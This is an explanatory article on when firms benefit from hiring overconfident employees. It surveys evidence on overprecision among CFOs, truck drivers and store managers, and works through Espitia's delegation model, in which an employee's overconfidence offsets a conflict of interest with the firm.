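# When firms prefer an overconfident employee: private information, conflicts of interest and the costs of underconfidence

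## What do overconfidence and conflict of interest mean when a firm delegates a decision?

Overconfidence is the habit of overestimating one's abilities, standing or knowledge. Researchers have found it in chief executives, traders, doctors, lawyers and entrepreneurs, and they mostly treat it as a source of bad decisions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once told an interviewer that it was the human bias he would remove if he could remove only one. Yet firms employ many overconfident people, and many of them make decisions on the firm's behalf.

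There is evidence that employers learn what their employees are like fairly quickly, so ignorance does not seem to explain why a firm would hire and keep an overconfident person when it could have someone who judges his information correctly. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) argues that the employee's misjudgement can offset a conflict between his interests and the firm's. To follow this argument, readers need to know the paper's definitions of "overconfident" and "conflict", which are narrower than the ordinary meanings.

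### Three kinds of overconfidence

Researchers long used "overconfidence" for three different errors. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), searched a database of psychology papers for the term and sorted the empirical studies by what they measured. About 64% dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and 5% with overplacement.

Overestimation means believing that one's own ability or performance is better than it is. Moore and Healy give the example of a student who thinks he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, found the same pattern at work in two years of weekly forecasts by truck drivers, who tended to predict more miles for the coming week than they ended up driving.

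Overplacement is wrongly believing that one is better than others. A student who knows her own score exactly can still overplace herself by underestimating her classmates. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied a similar error among managers whose pay depended on a repeated contest. After every round the managers learned how they had done relative to the others, but they still overestimated how well they would do in the next one.

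Overprecision means believing that one's information is more accurate than it is. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. The ranges come out too narrow. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa, 2020) includes corporate finance chiefs among its workplace cases. They gave ranges for the coming year's stock-market return, and the actual return usually fell outside them.

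We can picture a belief as a spread of possible values around a centre. An overestimator's centre is too high, while an overprecise person's spread is too narrow, wherever the centre is. Overprecision therefore doesn't imply optimism or pessimism. A manager who is far too sure that a project will fail is as overprecise as one who is far too sure that it will succeed.

These errors do not reliably occur together. Moore and Healy found that on hard quizzes, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy quizzes they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. With some popular tests, researchers cannot distinguish the errors. For example, a researcher might ask someone whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how sure he is of his answer. If he is too sure, he has both overestimated his performance on that question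 and overrated the precision of his knowledge.

Espitia's argument is only about overprecision, so it depends on how far a person trusts what he has seen. The truck drivers and the competing managers misjudged how good they were, which makes them weaker evidence for the argument than they seem.

### The delegated decision

In the model, a firm (in practice a chief executive, an owner or a head office) delegates a decision to an employee. Economists call the firm the principal and the employee the agent. The decision is a number, such as the size of a bonus or an investment. The best number depends on a fact that nobody knows for certain, called the state and written θ. Espitia measures the state in the same units as the decision, so θ is the action the firm would choose if it knew the fact. If a subordinate's work over the year merits a bonus of €10,000, then θ is 10, in thousands of euros.

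The employee privately observes a signal, s, about the state, and he cannot prove to the firm what it was. For example, a manager who has worked beside someone for a year has an undocumented impression of that person's work. The CEO can ask for that impression, but she cannot check the answer, and a manager who favors a larger bonus has a reason to distort it. In the basic version of the model, the firm also cannot pay the employee according to what he decides. It can either let him decide or decide without the signal.

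Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action that side prefers. If the employee picks x, the firm's payoff is −(x − θ)² and the employee's is −(x − y(θ))², where y(θ) is the action he prefers in state θ. Overshooting and undershooting by the same amount cause equal losses, and doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

An invented example illustrates a convenient consequence of this form of penalty. Suppose a subordinate's year is equally likely to have been poor or strong, and the CEO would want to pay nothing for a poor year and 10 for a strong one. The manager's impression is right four times in five, so after a favourable impression the chance of a strong year is 80%. What should the CEO want the manager to pay in that case?

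Paying 10 is exactly right with probability 0.8 and wrong by 10 with probability 0.2, for an expected penalty of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Paying 8 is never exactly right. It misses by 2 most of the time and by 8 the rest, and the expected penalty is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16. No other amount does better, and 8 is just the average of 10 and 0, weighted by their chances. In general,

E[(x − θ)² | s] = (x − E[θ | s])² + Var(θ | s).

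The last term is the uncertainty that remains after the signal, and no choice of x can change it. The term before it disappears only when x equals the average of θ given the signal. The average is the best choice because losses are squared. If the penalty were the plain distance, the CEO would want 10 after a favourable impression, because a strong year is more likely. Under squared losses, the rare large miss is penalised so heavily that the CEO does better by moving part of the way towards the unlikely state. The same algebra holds for the employee with y(θ) in place of θ, so he picks the average of his own preferred actions given the signal and how he reads it.

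After an unfavourable impression, the CEO would want a bonus of 2, again with an expected penalty of 16. With no impression, she would pay 5 and expect a penalty of 25. The manager's knowledge could therefore reduce her expected penalty by 9, and delegating to him would achieve the full reduction if he wanted exactly what she wants and read his impression correctly.

A well-calibrated manager gives his information exactly the weight it deserves. Here he treats his impression as right four times in five, since that is how often it is right. An overconfident manager might treat it as right nine times in ten. If he shares all the CEO's wishes, he then pays 9 or 1 where she would want 8 or 2, and her expected penalty rises from 16 to 17. An underconfident manager with the same wishes gives his impression too little weight. If he thinks it is right only seven times in ten, he pays 7 or 3, and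 the expected penalty is again 17.

Both still believe that half of all years are strong and that half of all impressions are favourable, so neither is an optimist or a pessimist. Espitia deliberately assumes that the firm and the employee agree on how often each state and each signal occurs, and can disagree only about how strongly a signal points to a state. Espitia compares them to people who have the same spreadsheets but merge them differently. The assumption is reasonable for many jobs, because anybody can learn base rates from experience, while it is much harder to check how far a single impression should change one's opinion. But it excludes the employee who thinks every project will succeed, and so a good part of what people commonly mean by an overconfident boss.

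### When the two sides want different things

So far the manager has had no preferences of his own, so giving his impression too much or too little weight could only cost the CEO money. Most managers do have their own preferences. Espitia defines the conflict of interest in a given state as the employee's preferred action minus the firm's, c(θ) = y(θ) − θ. It is positive where he wants more than the firm does and negative where he wants less. The average bias, E[c], is the conflict averaged over all states, weighted by their probability.

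Espitia's example is a CEO who picks a middle manager to set a subordinate's reward. The two more or less agree when the subordinate deserves a bonus, so the conflict of interest is close to zero in good states. It is large in bad states, when the subordinate deserves nothing or deserves to be fired, because the manager has to face this person and is reluctant to go as low as the CEO would.

Other managers would differ from the CEO in other ways. One might be generous across the board and want to add the same amount to every bonus. Another might dislike singling people out, and want to pay more than the CEO after a poor year and less than her after a strong one. With the numbers used above, and amounts in thousands of euros:

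| Manager | Wants to pay after a poor year (CEO: 0) | Wants to pay after a strong year (CEO: 10) | Conflict, poor year | Conflict, strong year | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous to everyone | 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reluctant to pay little | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dislikes differences | 3 | 7 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The generous manager and the reluctant one have the same average bias, so a CEO who looked only at total spending on bonuses could not tell them apart. But they set bonuses differently. If both are well-calibrated, the generous manager pays 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 after a favourable impression and 4 after an unfavourable one, which is 2 too much each time. The reluctant manager pays 8.8 and 5.2, which is 0.8 too much after a favourable impression and 3.2 too much after an unfavourable one. The manager who dislikes differences has an average bias of zero but disagrees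 with the CEO in every case.

All three want to pay more for a strong year than for a poor one. Espitia assumes at least this much agreement throughout (y rises with θ), so the model does not cover an employee who wants the opposite of what the firm wants.

Much of the theory assumes that the conflict of interest is the same in every state. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a head office that relies on a local manager to judge how much to invest in a new market. The manager knows the market better but would also like to run a bigger business, so in the main model his preferred investment exceeds the head office's by a fixed amount, whatever the market conditions. This simplification is natural for a manager who wants a bigger business, but it is a poor fit for the manager who cannot bring himself to withhold a bonus.

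### Where the model comes from

The Finnish economist Bengt Holmström first posed, in his 1977 doctoral thesis at Stanford, the problem of how much freedom to give an employee who knows more than the firm but wants something else. He developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation*, which appeared as a Northwestern University discussion paper and then, in 1984, as a book chapter, so later authors give different dates for the field's origin. Holmström is at least as well known for his work on effort that an employer cannot see, the subject of *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). Espitia leaves out that separate problem in *Confidence and Organizations*, where the employee does not choose how hard to work.

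In delegation models of Holmström's type, the firm pays no bonuses for good decisions. It controls the employee by fixing a set of permitted actions, from which he picks the one he likes best. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes the resulting trade-off. The firm has to give the employee some discretion if it wants to use what he knows, and he will use that discretion to move the decision toward his own preference. Holmström worked with squared losses and a constant conflict of interest. Later models let the conflict change with the state, and *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) allows for any pattern of disagreement. In all of this work, the employee may want something different from what the firm wants, but he interprets his information correctly.

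Espitia changed that last assumption in work presented at a conference in Frankfurt in August 2023 and first released as a discussion paper in Bonn in March 2024. The current version dates from January 2026. As in Holmström's model, the firm and the employee have different preferences, but the firm now chooses whom to employ instead of which actions to permit. Espitia calls this belief design, meaning the choice of how the firm would most like the employee to interpret his signals. Espitia mostly has hiring in mind. The candidates have the same preferences and would see the same information, but they differ in how much they trust it. The firm knows how much each candidate trusts the information, and the one it hires learns nothing about himself from being hired.

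## How common is overconfidence among employees, and what does it cost?

Economists have surveyed finance chiefs, senior managers, truck drivers and store managers, and found overconfidence more common than underconfidence in every group. Years of feedback do little to reduce it. Estimates of its cost vary much more, from close to zero to several per cent of a firm's value, and in the case of the truck drivers the employer gains overall.

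### Ranges that are too narrow

Duke University regularly surveys senior finance executives in the United States, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs), and asks them to predict the return over the next year on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Each executive gives a best guess, a low figure that the return has a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% interval, which should contain the actual return about 80% of the time.

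Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed more than 13,300 forecasts from 40 of these quarterly surveys between June 2001 and March 2011. The actual one-year return fell inside the CFOs' 80% intervals only 36% of the time, and only 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide. Given how much past one-year returns had varied, an accurate 80% interval would have been about 42 points wide, and only 3.4% of the CFOs gave one wider than that.

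The CFOs were overprecise but not optimistic on average. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and followed individual executives from one survey to the next, covering 14,800 forecasts by more than 2,800 people. The average forecast and the average actual return were both 5.0%. But the CFOs' intervals implied that returns have a standard deviation (how far they typically stray from their average) of 5.5%, when the true figure was 17.1%. Over the whole period, 31.5% of returns fell inside the intervals, and after mid-2011 only 24% did.

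The intervals are narrow enough to explain the overall figure. If returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 17.1%, an interval of the CFOs' average width, 14.3 points, contains about 32% of them even when it is centered on the mean. The drop to 24% is harder to interpret because all the CFOs in a given quarter forecast the same number, so one surprising year can make hundreds of them wrong at once. In the first survey of 2008, none of the 280 CFOs gave an interval that contained the coming year's return. The later CFOs may have been more overprecise, or the years they forecast may have been harder to foresee. The respondents also may not be representative, because only 5% to 8% of the executives responded to a typical survey in the earlier period.

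Ben-David and colleagues found that CFOs who were overprecise about the stock market were also overprecise about the returns on their own firms' projects, which suggests that the error is not just carelessness about an index they don't control. Barrero (2022), in *The micro and macro of managerial beliefs*, found the same error in managers' forecasts of their own firms' sales. His data come from a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, in which senior managers list five possible growth rates for the coming year and give each a probability. On average the managers did not overestimate growth, but their answers implied an average forecast error of about 4 percentage points, while the actual average error was close to 18 (Barrero 2019, the working-paper version).

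The managers' stated uncertainty still has some value. Using the same survey, Altig, Barrero and Bloom found in *Surveying Business Uncertainty* that managers who report more uncertainty later make larger errors. The managers seem to know which of their forecasts are less reliable, but to overestimate how reliable all of them are.

Overprecision also occurs outside finance. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa cite a study in which physicians were 88% confident in their diagnoses of pneumonia and right only 20% of the time.

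### Do overprecise people react too much?

Espitia's argument requires an employee who overreacts when his signal changes, and a narrow range does not prove that he does. Ben-David and colleagues point out that people may give narrow ranges because they overrate their ability to predict or because they underrate how much the world varies. The first makes them respond more to a signal, and the second makes them respond less.

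Suppose a firm's projects return 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A manager privately estimates that one project will return 20%, and the errors in such estimates also have a standard deviation of 10 points. His estimate and the base rate are equally reliable, so he should expect 15%. If he thinks the standard deviation of his errors is only 5 points, he gives his estimate a weight of four-fifths and expects 18%.

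A colleague with the same estimate might judge its accuracy correctly but believe that projects vary by only 5 points. He gives the estimate a weight of one-fifth and expects 12%. Both men would report a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, when the correct figure is 7. A survey like Duke's would therefore record them as equally overprecise, although the manager overreacts to the estimate because he trusts it too much, and the colleague underreacts because he thinks projects are more alike than they are.

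Espitia assumes that firm and employee agree on base rates, which rules out the colleague's mistake. The CFO surveys don't rule it out, and an executive who believes that the stock market has a standard deviation of 5.5% seems to be making it, at least in part.

Studies that track how forecasts move with news bear on this more directly, but their results conflict. Barrero found that managers overreacted. For each extra point of sales growth at the time of the survey, they overestimated the next year's growth by a further 0.2 points, so they were too optimistic when the firm was growing and too pessimistic when it was shrinking. *A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts* finds underreaction instead. Managers who erred in one direction tended to err in the same direction the next time, which suggests that they had only partly adjusted their forecasts to what they had learned.

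Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) offer a reason to expect overprecision and overreaction to occur together. They built on the theory of diagnostic expectations, in which people exaggerate the likelihood of whatever recent news has made more likely. In their version, a single distortion produces both forecasts that overreact and ranges that are too narrow, and the overreaction is stronger when the signal is weak. If this is right, an employee who acts on one undocumented impression should be especially prone to overreaction. The model was built to fit patterns in forecasting surveys, so it is only indirect evidence about how employees treat private information on the job.

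### Inflated views of one's own performance

Hoffman and Burks studied overestimation among 895 newly trained drivers whom a large American trucking company hired in late 2005 and 2006 and paid by the mile. About every Tuesday for up to two years, the drivers received a message on the truck's computer asking how many paid miles they expected to run in the next pay week. The researchers repeatedly assured them that the company would never see the answers.

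In the early weeks, the drivers' forecasts were on average about 500 miles too high, roughly a quarter of what they actually drove. After 100 weeks, the average was still 150 to 200 miles too high. The drivers differed a great deal, however. Some were well calibrated, and in 35% of cases a driver drove more miles than he had predicted.

On average only 28% of the drivers answered in a given week, which could have skewed the results, but the estimates hardly changed when Hoffman and Burks reweighted the sample to correct for who tended to answer. The drivers might also have been reporting hopes instead of expectations. To check this, the researchers randomly chose some of 272 drivers at a second trucking company to receive up to $10 a week for accurate forecasts, and later up to $50. Neither payment had a significant effect. The drivers there overpredicted by about 250 miles, and the margin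 of error around the $10 result allows for a reduction of at most about 130 miles, so the payments may have removed some of the overconfidence but not all of it.

Huffman and colleagues measured overplacement in a chain of food and beverage stores, where managers compete in a quarterly contest and the median bonus is about 22% of base salary. In late 2015 the researchers asked managers to guess which fifth of the next ranking they would land in, and paid about $22 for a correct guess.

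A manager who guesses too high may only have been unlucky that quarter, so Huffman and colleagues compared the guesses with a statistical prediction from each manager's past results. Only 77 managers had a long enough record for this comparison. Of these, 48% had guessed higher than their record justified and 21% had guessed lower. The degree of overconfidence was very similar when the researchers used a shorter record, which let them include less experienced managers.

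### Why feedback does so little

All of these people receive better feedback than most employees do. A CFO can look up the market's return a year after forecasting it, and a driver sees his mileage every week. They learn something from it. Boutros and colleagues found that after a return fell outside a CFO's interval, the CFO's next interval widened by about 2 points on average, from 12.3. After a return fell inside, the next interval was about 5.6 points narrower.

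If CFOs widened their intervals by 2 points after each miss, they would need about fourteen misses in a row to get from 12.3 points to 40.6, the width that the history of the index since 1950 would justify. In practice, they don't keep up even that pace. They widened their intervals by 3.0 points after the first miss, but by the ninth they no longer widened them at all. The worst-calibrated quarter of CFOs widened their intervals by about 3% after a miss, compared with about 24% for the best-calibrated quarter.

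Boutros and colleagues explain this without assuming that CFOs ignore evidence. CFOs who are already sure that the market varies little will treat a surprising year as a fluke. Each further year makes them surer, so the same surprise changes their estimate less. They may be updating in an orderly way, but from a mistaken initial belief.

The truck drivers also gave too little weight to their own mileage records, which matters for Espitia's argument. Hoffman and Burks fitted a model of learning and quitting to the data and estimated that drivers initially overestimated their weekly mileage by 674 miles, about a third of the true average of 1,993. A driver's mileage had a week-to-week standard deviation of 708 miles, but drivers behaved as though it were 1,673. They therefore attributed most bad weeks to bad luck. After 20 weeks, a driver gave his own record a weight of 38% when predicting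 his mileage, but the correct weight was 77%.

In Espitia's model these drivers count as underconfident, even though they think too well of themselves. An employer looking for someone who responds strongly to new information could easily end up with one of them by choosing the candidate with the highest opinion of his abilities.

Memory plays a part in the store managers' overconfidence. Huffman and colleagues asked them to recall their place in a ranking they had seen about two months earlier, and paid $1.50 for an answer within ten places. The best performers remembered accurately. Of all managers, 56% recalled a rank that was too good and 24% one that was too bad, and on average the recalled rank was more than 30 places too good. Managers with a flattering memory were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next ranking. Managers with more than two years' experience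 were no more accurate than newer ones. The pattern may be fairly general. In a paper on how memory shapes beliefs, Conlon lists other cases in which biased expectations and biased memories occur together, including expectations about the stock market.

If fifty weekly mileage reports barely change a driver's opinion of himself, then it looks fairly safe to assume that an employee learns nothing about himself from being hired, because being hired is much weaker evidence.

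### What it costs, and who pays

Barrero has the largest estimate of the cost to firms. In his model, managers decide how many people to employ, and hiring and layoffs both cost money. A manager who mistakes one good quarter for a lasting improvement hires people he later has to lay off. By comparing these managers with others who have accurate beliefs, Barrero estimates that the errors destroy 2.1% to 6.8% of the typical firm's value. Consumers also lose 0.5% to 2.3% of their welfare because so many firms hire and fire more than they should.

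Barrero's estimate combines two errors, overprecision and projecting current growth too far into the future, so overprecision alone would presumably cost less. The managers in the model also share the owners' aim of maximising the firm's value, so their misjudgements can only do harm. The figures are therefore a fair measure of what overconfidence costs when there is no conflict of interest, but they don't account for any losses from such a conflict that overconfidence might offset.

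Other researchers have found much smaller losses. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts*, managers make large forecasting errors that significantly distort their firms' investment, but the loss in firm value is limited and the loss to the economy negligible. Barrero notes that some earlier studies with small estimates used models without adjustment costs, which make the mistakes expensive in his own model. It may also matter that the managers in *A Quantitative Analysis* underreact to news, because a manager who underreacts avoids paying to hire people and then to dismiss them.

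Some direct evidence suggests that overprecise executives run firms differently. Ben-David and colleagues found that firms with more overprecise CFOs invest more and carry more debt, and that investment rises in the years after such a CFO takes office. They do not conclude that the CFO causes the increase. A firm that already plans to expand might look for a bolder CFO.

The truck drivers' overconfidence costs them money and benefits their employer. The company spent about $2,500 training each driver and earned that back only if the driver stayed. Among drivers with the same record, those who forecast 100 more miles for themselves were 6% less likely to quit. Hoffman and Burks used their model to simulate 20,000 drivers over 110 weeks with the overconfidence they had estimated, and again with half or all of it removed.

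| Per driver | Overconfidence as estimated | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit | $4,099 | $2,747 | $1,142 |
| Driver's welfare | $56,856 | $58,461 | $59,448 |
| Still employed after 20 weeks | 76% | 59% | 39% |
| Still employed after 60 weeks | 41% | 32% | 24% |

A driver's welfare is his earnings plus a dollar value for how much he likes or dislikes the job. Accurate beliefs raise it by about $2,600, or 5%, because he leaves sooner if the job doesn't suit him. The firm loses almost $3,000, nearly three-quarters of its profit on him. Hoffman and Burks draw no conclusion about whether the driver and the firm together gain or lose, because the answer depends on details of the model.

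The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the firm keeps its pay and training contract the same when drivers are no longer overconfident, although Hoffman and Burks reached similar conclusions in an earlier version where the firm could change them. The second is that drivers judge their prospects in other jobs correctly. If they overrated themselves equally everywhere, overconfidence would give them no reason to stay. Some evidence supports the second assumption, because only 12% of the drivers who left and answered a survey had gone to another long-haul trucking job, and overrating one's mileage matters much less in a job that doesn't pay by the mile. Still, drivers probably overrate their prospects elsewhere to some extent, though less than in their current job, which would make the true effect on profits smaller than the table shows.

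Overconfident managers can also do harm by keeping work they should delegate. Huffman and colleagues found that overconfident store managers tended to hire fewer assistant managers than the company's guidelines recommended. In an experiment, the same managers were more willing to pay for the right to choose which of two brain teasers a worker would try, even though the two were equally hard and the manager's own payment depended on the worker's success. Their stores did no worse overall. They tended to have higher profits and lower customer service scores, as one might expect with fewer assistants, though these differences did not appear in every version of the analysis.

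*Responsibility Hoarding by Overconfident Managers* (2025) models this behaviour as a result of overestimation. A manager and a subordinate share the output of two tasks, one of them critical, and the manager decides who does which. Each bears the full cost of his own effort but receives only part of what it produces. A manager who knows his own ability therefore sometimes hands over the critical task even when he would do it better himself. A manager who overrates his ability keeps the task more often than is in his own interest.

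In an invented example, the critical task has a weight of 80% in the output, a manager and his subordinate share the output equally, and the subordinate's ability is 10. A manager who has an ability of 12 and knows it delegates the critical task, and his payoff is 16.7. If he believes his ability is 15, he keeps the task, and his payoff falls to 11.8. Their combined payoff rises from 26.2 to 41.1, because he is the more able of the two and now works much harder. But if his true ability is 8 and he still believes it is 15, his payoff falls from 16.3 to 2.2, and the combined payoff falls from 25.0 to 21.9.

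In the model, only total output is visible, so a manager can blame a disappointing result on his subordinate's lack of ability and keep believing in his own. Under some conditions, he never learns that he is overconfident. This is another way overconfidence can survive feedback, but it is only a theoretical result so far, and nobody has measured how often this happens in firms.

### Where people are underconfident

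People think too little of themselves in fairly predictable situations. Besides the effects of test difficulty that Moore and Healy describe, Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa report that highly skilled people tend to underplace themselves. In one experiment they review, participants could bet on lotteries whose odds depended on their skill relative to others. Skilled participants took fewer risks than they did with ordinary lotteries, and unskilled participants took more. In Barrero's data, managers at the smallest firms were pessimistic about their sales, while the rest were unbiased.

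Underprecision, or giving ranges that are too wide, is rare. But Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa mention an experiment in which people paid for stating their confidence accurately were underconfident on both easy and hard questions. The effect shrank once the researchers allowed for how people treat risk and small probabilities. People who are new to a task also start with little overprecision, but it rises quickly after a little feedback.

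People who give new information too little weight are much easier to find. The truck drivers did so for two years. In laboratory studies, many participants who learn how they did on a test change their opinion of themselves less than they should, even when that opinion was too high to begin with. A firm that measured confidence only by asking candidates for ranges would probably conclude that such people hardly exist. It would find more of them by giving candidates new information and seeing how much they change their estimates.

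## How can an overconfident employee decide better for the firm than a well-calibrated one?

Barrero's estimates of the cost of overconfidence assume that managers share the owners' aims. Espitia considers an employee whose aims differ from the firm's, and who may therefore react less strongly to what he learns than the firm would like. If he trusts his information too much, he reacts more strongly, and up to a point his decisions move closer to the ones the firm would make.

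The simplest version of the model, with two states and two signals, contains the whole mechanism and fits the earlier bonus example.

### A manager who is reluctant to pay little

As before, poor and strong years are equally likely, the CEO wants to pay 0 for a poor year and 10 for a strong one, and the manager's impression is right four times in five. The manager now wants to pay 10 for a strong year and 2 for a poor one, whereas the reluctant manager described earlier wanted to pay 4 for a poor year. The conflict of interest is 2 in a poor year and 0 in a strong one, so the average bias is 1.

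Real managers do seem to behave like this. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* refers to a long line of research in which most managers avoid low ratings because they don't want to justify them to an unhappy employee or damage a relationship they depend on. Forman (2026), in *Why Leaders Should Let Minor Mistakes Slide*, adds that upset employees may retaliate by gossiping, working more slowly or damaging the company's products. These reasons apply to poor performers and hardly at all to good ones, as the example requires.

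The ratings themselves are weaker evidence. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) reports that 60% to 70% of employees end up in the top two categories of five-point rating scales, and that ratings differ too little between employees. But a manager could produce both patterns without any special reluctance to give low ratings.

Golman and Bhatia give the example of a manager, Alice, who knows that her employees' competence averages 50 points and sees one perform at 60 and another at 40. Her observations are noisy, so her best estimates of their competence are 56.4 and 43.6. She also minds underrating people six times as much as overrating them, so she adds 5.1 points to each estimate. Her ratings are closer together than the performances she saw, but a firm that knew how noisy her observations were would want that too. It would object only to the extra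 5.1 points, which both employees receive. In Espitia's terms, Alice resembles the manager who is generous to everyone, not the one who is reluctant to pay little.

From the CEO's point of view, the reluctant manager makes a different kind of mistake. If he is well-calibrated, he pays 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 after an unfavourable impression and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 after a favourable one. With the same impressions, the CEO would pay 2 and 8, so he overpays by 1.6 after an unfavourable impression and by 0.4 after a favourable one. Her expected loss is 17.36. Of this, 16 would remain even if she had his impression and decided herself, and the other 1.36 is the average of 1.6² and 0.4².

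So he pays 1 too much on average, and his two bonuses are only 4.8 apart when the CEO would want them 6 apart. A different level of confidence can widen that gap but cannot lower the average bonus.

### Confidence as a shift of probability

Espitia describes an employee's beliefs by the probability he gives to each combination of state and signal. The true probabilities in the example are 0.4 for a poor year with an unfavourable impression, 0.4 for a strong year with a favourable one, and 0.1 for each of the two mismatches. Other managers have a table like this one in mind:

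| | Unfavourable impression | Favourable impression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor year | 0.4 + τ | 0.1 − τ | 0.5 |
| Strong year | 0.1 − τ | 0.4 + τ | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The parameter τ (tau) measures the manager's confidence. If τ is positive, he is overconfident. He assigns too much probability to the matches and too little to the mismatches, so he thinks his impressions are right more often than they are. If τ is negative, he is underconfident, and if it is zero, he is well-calibrated.

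The row and column totals are the same for every τ, because Espitia requires every candidate to be right about how often each state and each signal occurs. A single number is therefore enough to describe a manager's confidence. If he adds something to the top left cell, he has to subtract the same amount from the other cell in that row and the other cell in that column, and add it to the last cell.

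A manager's confidence in his impression is the matching cell divided by its column total. If τ is 0.05, he thinks his impression is right with probability 0.45 / 0.5, or 90%. No cell can be negative, so τ cannot exceed 0.1 in this example. At 0.1, he believes mismatches never happen. If τ is −0.15, all four cells are 0.25, and he believes his impression has nothing to do with how the year went.

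The firm's problem is to pick the candidate whose τ it likes best.

### Why confidence cannot change the average action

With confidence τ, the manager pays a bonus of 3.6 − 16τ after an unfavourable impression and 8.4 + 16τ after a favourable one. Greater confidence lowers the first bonus by as much as it raises the second, and the two impressions are equally common, so his average bonus is 6 at every level of confidence. The CEO would pay 5 on average, so the manager's average bias is 1 however confident he is.

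This does not depend on the example's symmetrical numbers. After each signal, the employee picks the average of his own preferred actions, weighted by how likely he thinks each state is. To get his average action over many decisions, we multiply each action by how often its signal occurs and add up the results. This is the same as taking each cell of his table, multiplying it by the action he prefers in that state, and adding up all the cells. The cells in a row add up to the base rate of that state, so

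average action = y(θ₁) × (base rate of θ₁) + y(θ₂) × (base rate of θ₂).

This expression does not contain τ, so the employee's average action is the same however he interprets his signals, and it equals the action he would take with no signal.

Both of Espitia's restrictions matter here. If the employee misjudged the base rates, for example by thinking most years are strong, his average action would change. If he misjudged how often each signal occurs, the cells would no longer add up so neatly, because the frequencies he believes in would differ from the actual ones, which determine how often he takes each action.

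The result also relies on squared losses, which make the employee choose an average. In Golman and Bhatia's example, Alice adds a safety margin to her average, and the margin grows with her uncertainty. If she believed her observations were typically off by 4 points when they are really off by 6, their formula implies she would add 3.8 points to each rating instead of 5.1. Overprecision would spread out her ratings and also reduce her average bias, which it cannot do in Espitia's model. A firm whose managers pad their ratings because they are unsure might therefore gain more from overprecision than Espitia's numbers imply.

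### When overconfidence helps

For any level of confidence, Espitia divides the firm's expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = remaining uncertainty + (average bias)² + variance of the bias across signals.

The remaining uncertainty is what the firm would lose if it had the signal and decided for itself. In the last two terms, "bias" means the employee's action minus the action the firm would take after the same signal. For the well-calibrated manager, the three terms are 16, 1 and 0.36.

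Only the last part depends on confidence. It is positive because, with squared losses, an uneven bias causes a larger average loss than an even one. The manager who overpays by 1.6 half the time and by 0.4 the other half causes the CEO an average loss of 1.36. If he overpaid by 1 every time, the total overpayment would be the same, but her average loss would be only 1. The firm therefore wants an employee who errs by the same amount after every signal.

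With two signals and a fixed average, this happens when the gap between the employee's two actions equals the gap between the firm's. How wide these gaps are depends on how much the signal should change anyone's mind, and Espitia's formula measures this by |f|, the determinant of the table of true probabilities:

|f| = f(θ₁, s₁) × f(θ₂, s₂) − f(θ₁, s₂) × f(θ₂, s₁).

|f| is the product of the two match probabilities minus the product of the two mismatch probabilities, which is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15 in the example. It measures the strength of the link between signal and state. If impressions were unrelated to the year, a poor year and an unfavourable impression would coincide 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. They coincide 40% of the time, and |f| is the difference, 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. It is zero for a useless signal and, when both states are equally likely, at most 0.25, for a signal that is always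 right.

An employee with confidence τ believes that the link has strength |f| + τ. Let p₁ and p₂ be the frequencies of the low and the high signal. The gaps between the two actions are then

employee's gap = (y(θ₂) − y(θ₁)) × (|f| + τ) / (p₁p₂),

firm's gap = (θ₂ − θ₁) × |f| / (p₁p₂).

For the well-calibrated manager, the first is 8 × 0.15 / 0.25 = 4.8 and the second is 10 × 0.15 / 0.25 = 6, as before. The two are equal when the employee believes in a link that is stronger than the true one by the factor (θ₂ − θ₁) / (y(θ₂) − y(θ₁)). Solving for τ gives the best level of confidence:

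τ* = [(θ₂ − θ₁) / (y(θ₂) − y(θ₁)) − 1] × |f|.

In the example, the CEO wants the bonus to rise by 10 between a poor and a strong year, and the manager wants it to rise by 8. The ratio is 1.25, so the best manager thinks the link between his impressions and the subordinate's work is 1.25 times as strong as it really is, which gives τ* = 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375.

Espitia reaches the same formula by calculus. Plotted against τ, the firm's payoff curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak. At the peak, the firm's gain from slightly more confidence after one signal equals its loss after the other. If the peak lies beyond the largest possible τ, the firm wants the most confident employee possible.

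Espitia's Proposition 1 follows from the formula. An overconfident employee is best if the firm's preferred action rises more between the two states than the employee's does. If the employee's rises more, an underconfident employee is best, and if both rise by the same amount, a well-calibrated one is. Equivalently, an overconfident employee is best if the conflict of interest is larger in the state where the employee prefers the lower action. The reluctant manager meets this condition because he and the CEO disagree about poor years but agree about strong ones.

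The average bias does not affect whether an overconfident, underconfident or well-calibrated employee is best. For example, a manager who wants to add 5 to every bonus disagrees with the CEO far more than the reluctant manager does, but the CEO would want him to be well-calibrated. The accuracy of the signal does not affect which type is best either, but it does affect how much overconfidence is best, because |f| appears in the formula.

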